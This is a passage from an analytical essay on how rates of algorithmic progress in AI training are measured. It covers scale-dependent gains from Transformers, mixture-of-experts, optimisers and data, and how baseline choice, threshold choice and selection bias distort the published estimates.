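The 2023 figures are extrapolated far beyond the models Gundlach and colleagues trained. Their largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. The Transformer's fitted line has to be extended about five orders of magnitude past that to reach 2023 compute levels. The LSTM's line has to be extended about eight, because the fitted lines imply that an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a well-balanced Transformer of 2023.

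When Gundlach and colleagues widened or narrowed the gap between the two exponents by 25%, holding the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. In their abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, they reported a total gain of 6,930, about twice their current estimate. The scale-dependent share has varied much less. It was close to 90% in that abstract and stays above half in all the sensitivity tests.

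The fits start at 10¹⁶ FLOP and the LSTM runs end near 10¹⁷, so the LSTM's exponent rests on roughly a factor of ten in compute. Over so short a range, better tuning that lowered excess loss by 1.5% for the largest LSTMs, and not at all for the smallest, would narrow the gap between the exponents by about a quarter. The published confidence intervals on the exponents, at most ±0.001, reflect the scatter of points around the fitted line and don't account for this kind of error.

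The team tuned each design separately, trying eight learning rates at each of 11 model sizes. They also confirmed that the LSTM did worse with a second layer or with dropout, an older technique of randomly switching off parts of the network during training. This is more care than old baselines usually get. Still, the field spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, and the team concedes that thorough tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's curve. The larger LSTMs may also have been handicapped because their error signals reached back only 32 tokens, which was normal practice in 2017, while the Transformer used sequences of 128 tokens.

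Results from 2017 allow a rough check at larger scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* takes its estimate of the Transformer's gain from the paper that introduced the design, which reported compute for translation models. A base Transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP where the best earlier model had needed 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of about 23 times. A larger Transformer used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ where an ensemble of earlier networks had needed 1.2 × 10²¹, a gain of about 52 times. The gain is bigger at the larger scale, as a steeper curve predicts. But the lines from Gundlach and colleagues would give gains of roughly 90 and 170 times at those two budgets, three to four times the reported gains. This is a reason to suspect that the extrapolated numbers are too high, though I wouldn't call it a refutation, because translation is a different task and at least one of the rivals wasn't an LSTM.

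The true gain could also be larger than the lines suggest, if the LSTM's curve flattens somewhere beyond 10¹⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's Anson Ho notes that the effect of scale might itself change with scale, and would like to see the experiment repeated with far more compute. For now, there is good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but the figure of 3,360 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

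### Mixture-of-experts models

Gundlach and colleagues assigned mixture-of-experts models a constant twofold gain over dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Most studies that measure the gain at several training budgets find that it is larger than twofold and grows with the budget.

The most systematic study is *Towards Greater Leverage* by Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group, who trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters. They first worked out good learning rates, batch sizes and splits between model size and data for each compute budget, then compared dense and mixture-of-experts models on budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The gain from mixture-of-experts rose as the model used a smaller fraction of its experts on each token, and it rose with compute for every design they tried. For a model that uses about 3% of its experts on each token,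 their fitted law implies that the gain grows by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute and reaches just over 7 at 10²² FLOP.

They then tested the prediction. A model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which it used 0.85 billion on each token, matched a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters with less than a seventh of the compute, after both were trained on the same trillion tokens. The extrapolation succeeded over more than a factor of ten, but it confirms the size of the gain at only one compute budget, which is little evidence of how fast the gain grows. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), an earlier report on the same group's Ling models, found an average gain of about threefold between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, also rising with compute.

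*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) uses over 100 training runs to estimate a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, rising past 40-fold beyond 10²⁵. The estimate at 10²⁰ FLOP is several times what Tian and colleagues' law gives, but the gain grows more slowly, by about 15% for each tenfold increase in compute.

An earlier study by Clark and colleagues (2022) concluded the opposite, that dense models overtake mixture-of-experts models once both are large enough. Krajewski and colleagues convincingly attribute this result to Clark's team training every model on the same 130 billion tokens, which was too little text for the larger ones. In Krajewski's fits, loss falls faster with extra data in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones (exponents of 0.147 and 0.127, respectively), so a fixed dataset removes this advantage. Krajewski's team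 also allowed experts to be smaller than usual, which helps at almost every compute budget. A gain can therefore appear to grow or shrink with scale depending on what the experimenter holds fixed.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* reaches a similar view on looser reasoning. It divides innovations into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or do harm at small scale but help at larger scale. It counts the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and sparse attention (in which each token looks at only some of the others) as compute-dependent. This sorting rests largely on arguments about where each method is most useful. Sparse attention is included because it matters most for very long texts, which take a lot of compute to process, but that isn't the same as having a steeper loss curve. The experiments used two sizes of nanoGPT,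 a small open-source language model. Compute-independent methods together gave a gain of up to 3.5, while the compute-dependent ones were roughly neutral on the larger model and harmful on the smaller one.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that if the gain from mixture-of-experts models grows with scale, Gundlach and colleagues have understated their own case. Replacing their factor of 2 with Tian's 7 would raise the total from 3,360 to about 12,000 and the scale-dependent share from 88% to 97%. A factor of 7 is too high for 2023, because the fine-grained designs behind it came into use later, but it is a better guide to progress since then.

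### Gains that stay level or shrink

Researchers disagree about whether a change of method can alter the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found little change in exponents across architectures or optimisers, and several theorists who think the exponent depends mainly on the data. They also cite Droppo and Elibol (2021), who found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs in models of speech. The disagreement may arise partly because some studies measure improvement against data and others against compute. Bansal and colleagues studied how translation models improve with more data, and two designs can improve at the same rate with extra data but at different rates with extra compute.

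Optimisers, the rules that turn a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters, are the clearest case of a gain that seems to shrink as models grow. For years most developers have used one called AdamW, and the inventors of rival optimisers often claim to double its training speed. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They found that much of the claimed speed-up came from comparisons with badly tuned baselines. In one widely copied recipe, correcting AdamW's learning rate alone doubled its speed. The best alternatives, such as Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest.

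Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute the trend in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They derive how the learning rate and related settings should change as a model gets wider and deeper. With those rules, Muon and two similar optimisers stay about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but with the wrong rules the advantage quickly disappears. They also note that when the scaling exponent is 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute. Wen's lowest figure comes from models trained on eight times the usual amount of text, so the two results may not directly conflict. But if imperfect tuning at large sizes can make a constant gain appear to shrink, then a constant gain over LSTMs can appear to grow when the large LSTMs are imperfectly tuned.

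Converted to a common measure, the change in the gain for each tenfold increase in compute, the results so far are:

| Change of method | Gain multiplies by | Source |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern Transformer | 2.4 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's, from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Dense to mixture-of-experts, 3% of experts in use | 1.26 | Tian and colleagues |
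| Dense to mixture-of-experts, fine-grained | 1.15 | Krajewski and colleagues |
| Retro to modern Transformer | 1.1 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| AdamW to Muon and similar | 1.0 | Qiu and colleagues |
| AdamW to Muon and similar | 0.9 | Wen and colleagues |

These figures partly support the simple product. Treating algorithmic efficiency as one number works tolerably well while the architecture stays the same, but badly when it changes. A forecaster who measures the gain between two dense Transformers and applies it to a budget a thousand times larger will be off by about a third. For the gain between the LSTM and the Transformer, the error would be a factor of about 15.

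The gain from data filtering may turn into a loss as training scale grows. Developers usually discard most of the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and train on what they judge to be the best of it. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from the archive with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1%. They trained larger and larger models for longer and longer, repeating the text many times. The unfiltered sample was the worst choice with little compute, but it ended up the best for models of 330 million parameters or more. Large models even learned something from documents whose words were in random order, presumably because related words still appeared together.

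Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens to see how the crossing point moves. They project that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, the whole archive before 2023, training on unfiltered data could beat using one standard filter from about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 2,000 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, so filtering still helps for now. The projection also extends far beyond the range of the experiments, but other work supports the mechanism. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reports that for models trained on images and captions, the strictest filter was best at a small budget and the loosest at a budget 20 times larger, because a small set of good examples becomes less useful with repetition.

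### Better data as the main source of progress

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two networks look fairly similar. A few old ideas that yield larger gains as training scale grows could explain part of such an improvement. The rival explanation is that developers have found much better text to train on.

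*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that most algorithmic gains come from better data, based on experience in the field and with little formal evidence. Its best example compares two open models. Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and test-like questions. Spending on data also supports the claim. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-written training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and Millidge believes most of it came from the big AI companies. Millidge also proposed training models with old and new recipes on old and new data, using the same compute, to see whether the change in recipe or the change in data matters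 more.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of the two on budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever collection resembled it. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a gain of 12.0 and six years of better recipes gave 3.7. The data gain didn't seem to depend much on the recipe, since adding one effect for the recipe and one for the data accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

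This finding does not necessarily contradict that of Gundlach and colleagues, because the two studies hardly overlap. Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their period excludes the switch to Transformers, the largest gain in the other study. They measure benchmark scores, which developers can raise by choosing training text that resembles the questions. Gundlach and colleagues measure loss on one fixed dataset, and such choices barely improve it. It is quite possible that changes of architecture produced most of the improvement in loss from 2012 to 2023 and that data produced most of the gain in benchmark scores after 2019.

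Patel and Han doubt that their ratio holds at the frontier. Small models have little capacity and gain a lot from carefully selected data, whereas large ones can learn from almost any data, as the filtering experiments also suggest. Many recipe changes are meant to keep very large training runs from failing in ways that a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP would not. Both points suggest that data matters less, relative to recipes, in the largest runs. However, the study left out synthetic data and text written by paid experts, which are central to Millidge's argument.

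Attributing algorithmic gains to better data doesn't settle whether they can be forecast separately from hardware and spending. If better data cuts the compute needed for a given performance by the same factor at every training scale, forecasters can still multiply the three trends together, though the third is mislabelled as algorithmic. If that factor changes with scale, as it does for the Transformer, simple multiplication no longer works. Ho thinks both data and scale dependence have been important, and observes that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that improvement, but methods that help only in larger training runs can't.

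### Reinforcement learning

Everything above concerns pretraining. Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. The largest public study of how this scales is by Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 hours of time on graphics chips. Performance in their runs follows an S-shaped curve. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), gives the formula as

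score = r₀ + (ceiling − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where r₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, C is the compute spent on it, C_mid is the compute at which half the improvement has arrived, and B controls how sharply the curve rises.

Suppose two methods have the same r₀ and ceiling. If they differ only in C_mid, the gain from the better one is constant. If they differ in B, the gain is a power of compute, as it is for two pretraining methods with different exponents. A difference in ceilings has a larger effect. Take an old method with a ceiling of 0.5 and a new one with a ceiling of 0.6, and set r₀ to 0 and both B and C_mid to 1. With one unit of compute, the new method scores 0.3, and the old one needs 1.5 units to match it. With four units, the new method scores 0.48, and the old one needs 24 units to match it, so the gain has risen from 1.5 to 6. With five units, the new method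 reaches 0.5, which the old one can't reach with any amount of compute. From there on, the compute-equivalent gain is undefined, and so is effective compute measured against the old method.

According to the survey, larger batches and longer answers raise the performance that training can eventually reach but slow early progress, so they look worse in short runs and better in long ones. The size of the underlying model matters even more. A large mixture-of-experts model matched the performance of a dense model with 8 billion parameters using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The gain from each dollar spent on reinforcement learning therefore depends on how much the developer has already spent on pretraining.

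None of this measures how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with total training compute. Forethought thinks this gain probably depends strongly on scale, because a model has to solve some problems by itself before training can reinforce its successes, and because the performance of small models levels off much lower than that of large ones. It also explains that a clean test is hard because reinforcement learning comes after several other stages that affect the result, and because its main value is probably in helping models with problems unlike those they trained on, where there is no agreed measure of performance.

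## Why the measured rate depends on the baseline

If researchers knew the scaling curve of every training method exactly, they could calculate the gain of any method over any other at any budget. But if the curves aren't parallel, they still couldn't give a single rate of algorithmic progress, because the rate would depend on which old method they used as the baseline and how good a model they wanted to train.

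### The choice of reference algorithm

Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer of the same design every year, increasing only the compute. The compute-equivalent gain of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but it stays at a factor of two when measured against a dense Transformer, which is a growth rate of 0%.

The rate against a dense Transformer is zero only if the twofold gain is constant. If the gain grows with scale as Tian and colleagues found, and compute rises 4.1-fold a year, that rate is about 15%. The rate against the LSTM also rises, so the gap between the baselines remains.

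Both rates describe the same models, and both can be right, because the unit of effective compute depends on the reference algorithm. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted (0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer), 4.1-fold annual growth in compute raises the gain over the LSTM by 73% a year, a little more than their own figure. Effective compute then grows 7.1-fold a year in LSTM FLOP and 4.1-fold in Transformer FLOP. But a tenfold increase in LSTM FLOP removes only 14% of an LSTM's excess loss, while a tenfold increase in Transformer FLOP removes 19% of a Transformer's. In either unit, the excess loss of the developer's models falls by 12% a year.

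A forecaster can use either baseline, provided the scaling law and the growth rate come from the same one. Someone who combines the 7.1-fold growth rate from a study of progress since the LSTM with the scaling law for a modern Transformer will expect excess loss to fall by 17% a year. They will then expect models to reach in four years a loss that actually takes about five and a half.

Gundlach and colleagues rightly distinguish this problem from the general warning that past progress does not guarantee future progress. When an ordinary trend ends, people who keep measuring it see it end. But the gain over the LSTM can keep rising after the last invention, so a forecaster could keep measuring rapid progress against that fixed baseline "while realizing none of these gains in practice", as they put it.

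*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* in effect uses a third baseline, a 2018 Transformer with well-chosen settings. It gives a rough guess that changes to the learning algorithm itself have since improved efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. This excludes gains from better data and from methods for handling long texts. The estimate is probably closer than the LSTM figure to what most people mean when they ask how quickly researchers are finding better algorithms.

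### The choice of threshold

After choosing a reference algorithm, a researcher must also choose a performance level at which to compare algorithms. Hernandez and Brown measured their 44-fold gain at AlexNet's level, which was 79.1% on a test that counts an image as correctly classified if the right label is among the model's first five guesses.

The measured gain depends heavily on when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through its data but had already reached 78.8% after 62. Had its developers stopped there, the target would have been 0.3 percentage points lower and the measured gain would have fallen to 30-fold. AlexNet used almost a third of its compute on those last 0.3 points, which makes the 2019 network's gain look larger because it didn't need to do the same.

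In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to 124 image classifiers to calculate how long the compute needed for a given accuracy took to halve. They measured accuracy by each classifier's first guess only, and AlexNet scores about 63% by that measure. The last column converts their halving times into yearly gains.

| Accuracy to reach | Time for required compute to halve | Gain per year |
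|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

Erdil and Besiroglu summarise this as a roughly tenfold difference in halving time, nearly all of which comes from the last row. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time changes by a factor of only 1.4, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in these estimates. Hernandez and Brown had found something similar when they repeated their measurement at the level of ResNet-50, a much better network than AlexNet. Efficiency doubled every 17 months at that level and every 16 months at AlexNet's, and they were surprised that the two were so close.

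The last row is so extreme because an old method may be unable to reach a modern score with any realistic amount of compute. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, accuracy is the product of a compute term and a data term, both always below one. More compute therefore can't raise accuracy above the data term, and the compute needed rises steeply as the target approaches that limit. The rate of a quarter of a millionfold a year is correct but not useful. For such cases, Hernandez and Brown recommend looking at a graph of the whole scaling curve instead.

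An easy threshold, by contrast, makes better algorithms look unimportant, because even the old method soon reaches it with more compute. This matters because forecasters mostly care about abilities that are hard to reach.

Language models show the same sensitivity. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, covers models released between 2023 and 2025. For each capability level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The slopes differ between levels, and the post summarizes them as 16-fold to 60-fold a year, including gains from post-training. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho mentions one threshold at which this method gives 30,000-fold a year. Ho treats that as an outlier, because few models reach any one level and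 a line through a handful of points can have almost any slope. Some of the spread is therefore noise, but even perfect data would leave a difference between easy and hard thresholds.

### Single gains that don't multiply

Multiplying the gains from separate improvements can overstate their joint effect. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, this method predicted a gain of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues found the same for the four post-2017 refinements to the Transformer alone. The gains measured by undoing each refinement separately multiplied to 3.55, but undoing all four together showed a gain of only 1.33.

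Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by analogy with a car. A Ford Model T engine may run worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because the surrounding parts don't suit it. Anyone who judged engines by this experiment would overestimate their improvement, and the same would happen with gearboxes. Optimisers are a likely example in AI. Adam makes Transformers more efficient, but most of the best LSTMs used a different optimiser.

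The direction of the error depends on which model the experimenter starts from. Suppose two refinements double efficiency together but do nothing separately. Removing either one from the new model halves efficiency, so each appears to be worth a factor of two, and multiplying them gives four when the true gain is two. Adding either one to the old model changes nothing, so each appears to be worth a factor of one, and their product is also one. Gundlach and colleagues started from the new model, which is why they would expect multiplication to overestimate the gain. An experimenter who started from the old model could find that multiplication underestimates it.

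The size of the shortfall is unclear because it depends on how the gains are measured. Fitted scaling curves give 1.33 for the four refinements together and 7.9 for the whole step from the LSTM. In a footnote, Gundlach and colleagues report that comparing individual training runs instead gives 2.7 and 5.9. Multiplying the four separate gains therefore overstates their joint effect by a factor of 2.7 if the joint effect is taken from the fitted curves, and by 1.3 if it is taken from individual runs. There is good reason to distrust the product of published gains, but these two estimates differ too much to justify a standard discount.

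Batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, cut the compute needed to match one image classifier's accuracy by a factor of 14. GoogLeNet, a 2014 design, cut compute by a factor of 4.3 relative to AlexNet by other means. These gains multiply to about 60, more than the 44-fold total that Hernandez and Brown measured, although the 14-fold gain comes from a harder accuracy target. When they tried to train a recent network without batch normalisation, it didn't learn at all. Taken literally, that makes the gain from batch normalisation infinite, but they suspected that more careful starting values would have fixed the problem.

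### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

When the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, their share of AI progress has no unique value.

A new method has a gain of 5 over an old one at 10¹⁸ FLOP and a gain of 500 at 10²³ FLOP. A developer moves from the old method at 10¹⁸ FLOP to the new method at 10²³ FLOP. The old method would need 500 × 10²³ FLOP to match the final model, so effective compute has grown by a factor of 5 × 10⁷, or 7.7 orders of magnitude.

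If the developer switches method first, at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the switch gives a 5-fold gain, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. The increase in compute then accounts for the remaining 7.0 orders of magnitude, even though the number of FLOP rises by only 5.0. If the developer buys the compute first, the increase in compute accounts for 5.0 orders of magnitude, and the switch, now at 10²³ FLOP, gives a 500-fold gain, or 2.7 orders of magnitude.

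| Order of counting | Credit to algorithms | Credit to compute | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms first | 0.7 | 7.0 | 9% |
| Algorithms last | 2.7 | 5.0 | 35% |
| Average of the two | 1.7 | 6.0 | 22% |

Compute alone would have added 5.0 orders of magnitude, and the new method alone 0.7. The other 2.0 come from the rise in the method's gain from 5-fold to 500-fold, which requires both the method and the extra compute. If the two factors are counted one after the other, all of that 2.0 is attributed to the one counted second.

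The last row is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It averages what each member adds over every order in which the members could join. With two factors there are two orders, so each factor gets half of the 2.0 they produce jointly. Changing the reference algorithm doesn't affect the shares in this example if both methods follow power laws. Measured in the new method's FLOP, the total gain is only 5.5 orders of magnitude, but algorithms still account for between 9% and 35% of it.

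Erdil and Besiroglu used the Shapley value to divide gains in image classification among algorithms, compute and data. This method averages each factor's contribution over the six orders in which the three can be added. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, their summary of the work, puts the overall split at roughly 45% for compute, 45% for algorithms and 10% for data, but the shares vary a lot with the pair of models compared. Algorithms account for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, which trained on no more data than AlexNet, and 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, which trained with much more data and compute.

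The Shapley value is the only rule that meets a full set of conditions for fair division, including that the shares add up to the whole and that two factors that always contribute equally get equal shares. But there is no reason to apply a standard of fairness to the causes of a model's performance. If nobody had invented the new method in the example, the developer would have ended up 2.7 orders of magnitude short, or 35% of the total. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the shortfall would have been 7.0 orders of magnitude, or 91%. Together, those losses come to 126% of the total progress. The 22% share that the Shapley value assigns to algorithms matches neither loss, so a government would be wrong to read it as the effect of restricting algorithmic research.

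### Questions that a stated baseline can answer

Rates of algorithmic progress are still meaningful even though they depend on the baseline. Anyone who uses them can reply that a rate is well defined once its reference algorithm, scale and treatment of data are stated, and that many practical questions already include a baseline.

Measuring how quickly an existing ability comes to need less compute means holding the level of ability fixed. For someone who wants to know when a university will be able to train a model as good as GPT-2, gains at 10²⁶ FLOP are irrelevant. An ongoing contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, measures progress of this kind by having contributors compete to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss in the least time. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses the contest's records to estimate that efficiency at this scale rose 1.61-fold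 a year from 2019 to 2026. A larger study led by Gundlach gives 1.58-fold a year at 10¹⁸ FLOP from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach admits that the match is suspiciously close. Some of it must be luck, because over the four years that both estimates cover, one gives a total gain of 6.8-fold and the other 2.9-fold.

The stated baseline also has to include the data. The speedrun holds the training text fixed, and its total gain since 2019 is about 30-fold. Gundlach estimates that better text, and better use of it, would raise that to around 300-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that the training needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold over the same seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

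Predicting how long a limit on the size of training runs will stay effective requires the rate of algorithmic progress at fixed compute. Forethought discusses a proposed treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, whose drafters assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. If part of that fall came from ever larger training runs, the limit would stay effective for longer than they think. Forethought illustrates the difference with an earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, in which algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the path that compute actually took, but only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Over the study's 11 years, that is 2.5-fold a year against 1.6-fold. The drafters would need the rate at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is neither of these.

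For forecasting next year's largest models, the natural baseline is this year's best method at this year's scale. A rate measured from the LSTM will mostly mislead. Over a year or two, the choice of scale hardly matters. Choosing a baseline for a 2032 forecast is harder, because the forecast requires estimating the gains from methods nobody has invented yet, at budgets far larger than any at which researchers have tried the old ones.

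## Whether past records can separate compute from algorithms

Most published rates of algorithmic progress come from records of models that developers trained for other reasons. For most of the period these records cover, compute grew while methods improved. Crediting algorithms with whatever improvement the extra compute doesn't explain is therefore less reliable than it would be if one had sometimes changed without the other.

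### One trend and two unknowns

Suppose the best model's score on some test rises 12 points a year while training compute quadruples each year, an increase of 0.6 orders of magnitude. How much of the gain came from compute depends on how many points a tenfold increase in compute would add if methods stayed the same. Nobody can work out that number from the trend, and each guess implies a different rate of algorithmic progress.

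| Points from ten times more compute | Yearly points from compute | Yearly points left over | Implied algorithmic gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 9 | 63× |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 4× |
| 15 | 9 | 3 | 1.6× |
| 20 | 12 | 0 | none |

All four rows fit the record perfectly, and more years of the same growth wouldn't help distinguish them. When compute grows at a steady rate, its logarithm rises in a straight line over time, so a regression can't separate the effect of compute from that of calendar time.

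If compute grows fourfold again next year, the forecast in every row is another 12 points. If compute stops growing, the forecasts are 9, 6, 3 and 0 points.

Real records are a little better than this, because a university may train a small model in the same month that Google trains a large one. A regression estimates the value of compute mostly from differences in compute between models trained in the same year. The estimate is imprecise when these differences are few and noisy, and wrong when the developers with more compute also differ in other ways.

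### The regression behind the eight-month figure

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, is the standard attempt. It uses more than 200 results for language models from 2012 to 2023 on two collections of text, WikiText and Penn Treebank. With the constants renamed, its main equation is

loss = L₀ + k₁ × N^(−α) × e^(−uT) + k₂ × D^(−β) × e^(−vT)

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data and T is the number of years since a reference date. The two terms with T in them represent algorithmic progress. Each passing year has the same effect on loss as multiplying N by one fixed factor and D by another. The efficiency with which models use data, for example, grows at the rate v/β, which is the yearly fall in loss that more data doesn't explain, divided by the strength of data's own effect.

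Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. The first version of their paper gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The version for the NeurIPS conference later in 2024 gave a wider interval of 2 to 22 months, or 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year, even though it was only a 90% interval. The central estimate hardly changed, so people who quote only the eight months may have missed how much less certain it became.

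The equation also assumes that the quality of algorithms depends only on the year. A graduate student and a frontier company training models in the same year get the same k, exponents and yearly multiplier. Because the exponents never change, the yearly terms absorb any advantage that grows with training scale, like the Transformer's over the LSTM, as if it came from further inventions.

### Developers choose their own compute

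Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, starts from the observation that the year-only assumption is hard to believe. It would mean that Anthropic's algorithms in 2025 were no better than xAI's, and xAI's no better than a university's. So Whitfill lets each developer's data efficiency differ from that year's average by an amount ε, which appears in no dataset. If the floor is zero and the model is large enough that its size doesn't limit it, the equation reduces to

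ln(loss) = constant − β × ln D − v × T − β × ε.

The regression includes D and T but leaves out ε. This is harmless if ε is unrelated to D, but companies choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments.

The error can go in either direction. If the companies with the largest datasets also have the best engineers, each extra token looks more powerful than it is, so the regression overestimates β and underestimates algorithmic progress. But a company with much better algorithms may be able to release the leading model with modest amounts of data and see no reason to pay for more, while its rivals spend heavily to keep up. Extra data then looks less useful than it is, and the regression overestimates algorithmic progress. Whitfill doesn't claim to know which case is more common.

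To gauge the size of the error, Whitfill simulated results using the dataset sizes and years in Ho's collection and a true rate of 45% a year on a natural-log scale (about 1.57-fold). The regression estimated 16.5% when ε and the logarithm of D had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These figures depend on Whitfill's assumption about how widely developers differ, but moderate selection is evidently enough to double the estimate or cut it by more than half.

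Whitfill also offers a rough correction. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho's regression. Since the rate of progress is v/β, a β nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal." Dividing the growth rate by nine would turn 2.8-fold a year into about 12% a year.

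Ho may have conceded too much. Whatever the selection, the regression has to reproduce the average yearly fall in loss, because Whitfill defines ε to be unrelated to the year. Write s for the yearly growth of ln D, g for the true growth rate of data efficiency, and β′ and g′ for the regression's estimates of β and g. Whitfill's algebra then implies

β′ × (g′ + s) = β × (g + s).

Ho's estimate of g′ was about 0.9. With β′ at 0.04 and β at 0.37, the true rate g is negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year, and Whitfill's simulated results imply that they grew roughly 2.6-fold a year. Selection therefore can't explain the whole gap between 0.04 and 0.37 unless algorithms were getting worse. Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their collection, and Whitfill allows for many other causes. This rules out a ninefold correction but not the general argument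 about selection.

One side of this equation is the estimated total yearly improvement, and the other is the true total. Because the two are equal, selection changes only how the estimate divides that total between data and algorithms.

### Later estimates and how they choose a row

Epoch AI's early 2026 review, also by Ho, collects the published estimates of algorithmic gains in pretraining. Their error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. All the estimates come from records of existing models, and the training compute in those records is often a guess.

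One way around the problem is to hold performance fixed, as MIRI's 2025 post did, which avoids having to estimate how much a tenfold increase in compute improves performance. Rates found this way are noisy because they come from lines drawn through a handful of models. They are also probably too high, because developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks and trained them to reason.

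Distillation inflates the measured gain too. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the earlier BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute. A record that lists only DistilBERT's own compute shows a gain of thirty or forty times, even though BERT had to be trained first.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, instead fixes the slope for its main estimate, which amounts to picking one row of the table above. It reports somewhat faster progress than earlier work, though broadly in line with it. The estimate's reliability depends on the assumed slope. In the table, halving the value of compute from 10 points to 5 raises the algorithmic gain from fourfold to 63-fold a year.

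Ho still thinks the evidence supports a gain of "several times" a year, partly because different methods agree on that much. That agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share the same trend and many of the same models. A better argument compares two OpenAI models that took the same amount of training compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The later model does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and Ho puts the implied gain at two to five times a year. No trend in compute can explain the difference, since both models used the same amount. This is about as close to an experiment as the public record allows, but converting the gap in scores into a ratio of compute still requires an estimate of how scores rise with compute.

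### An impossibility theorem from economics

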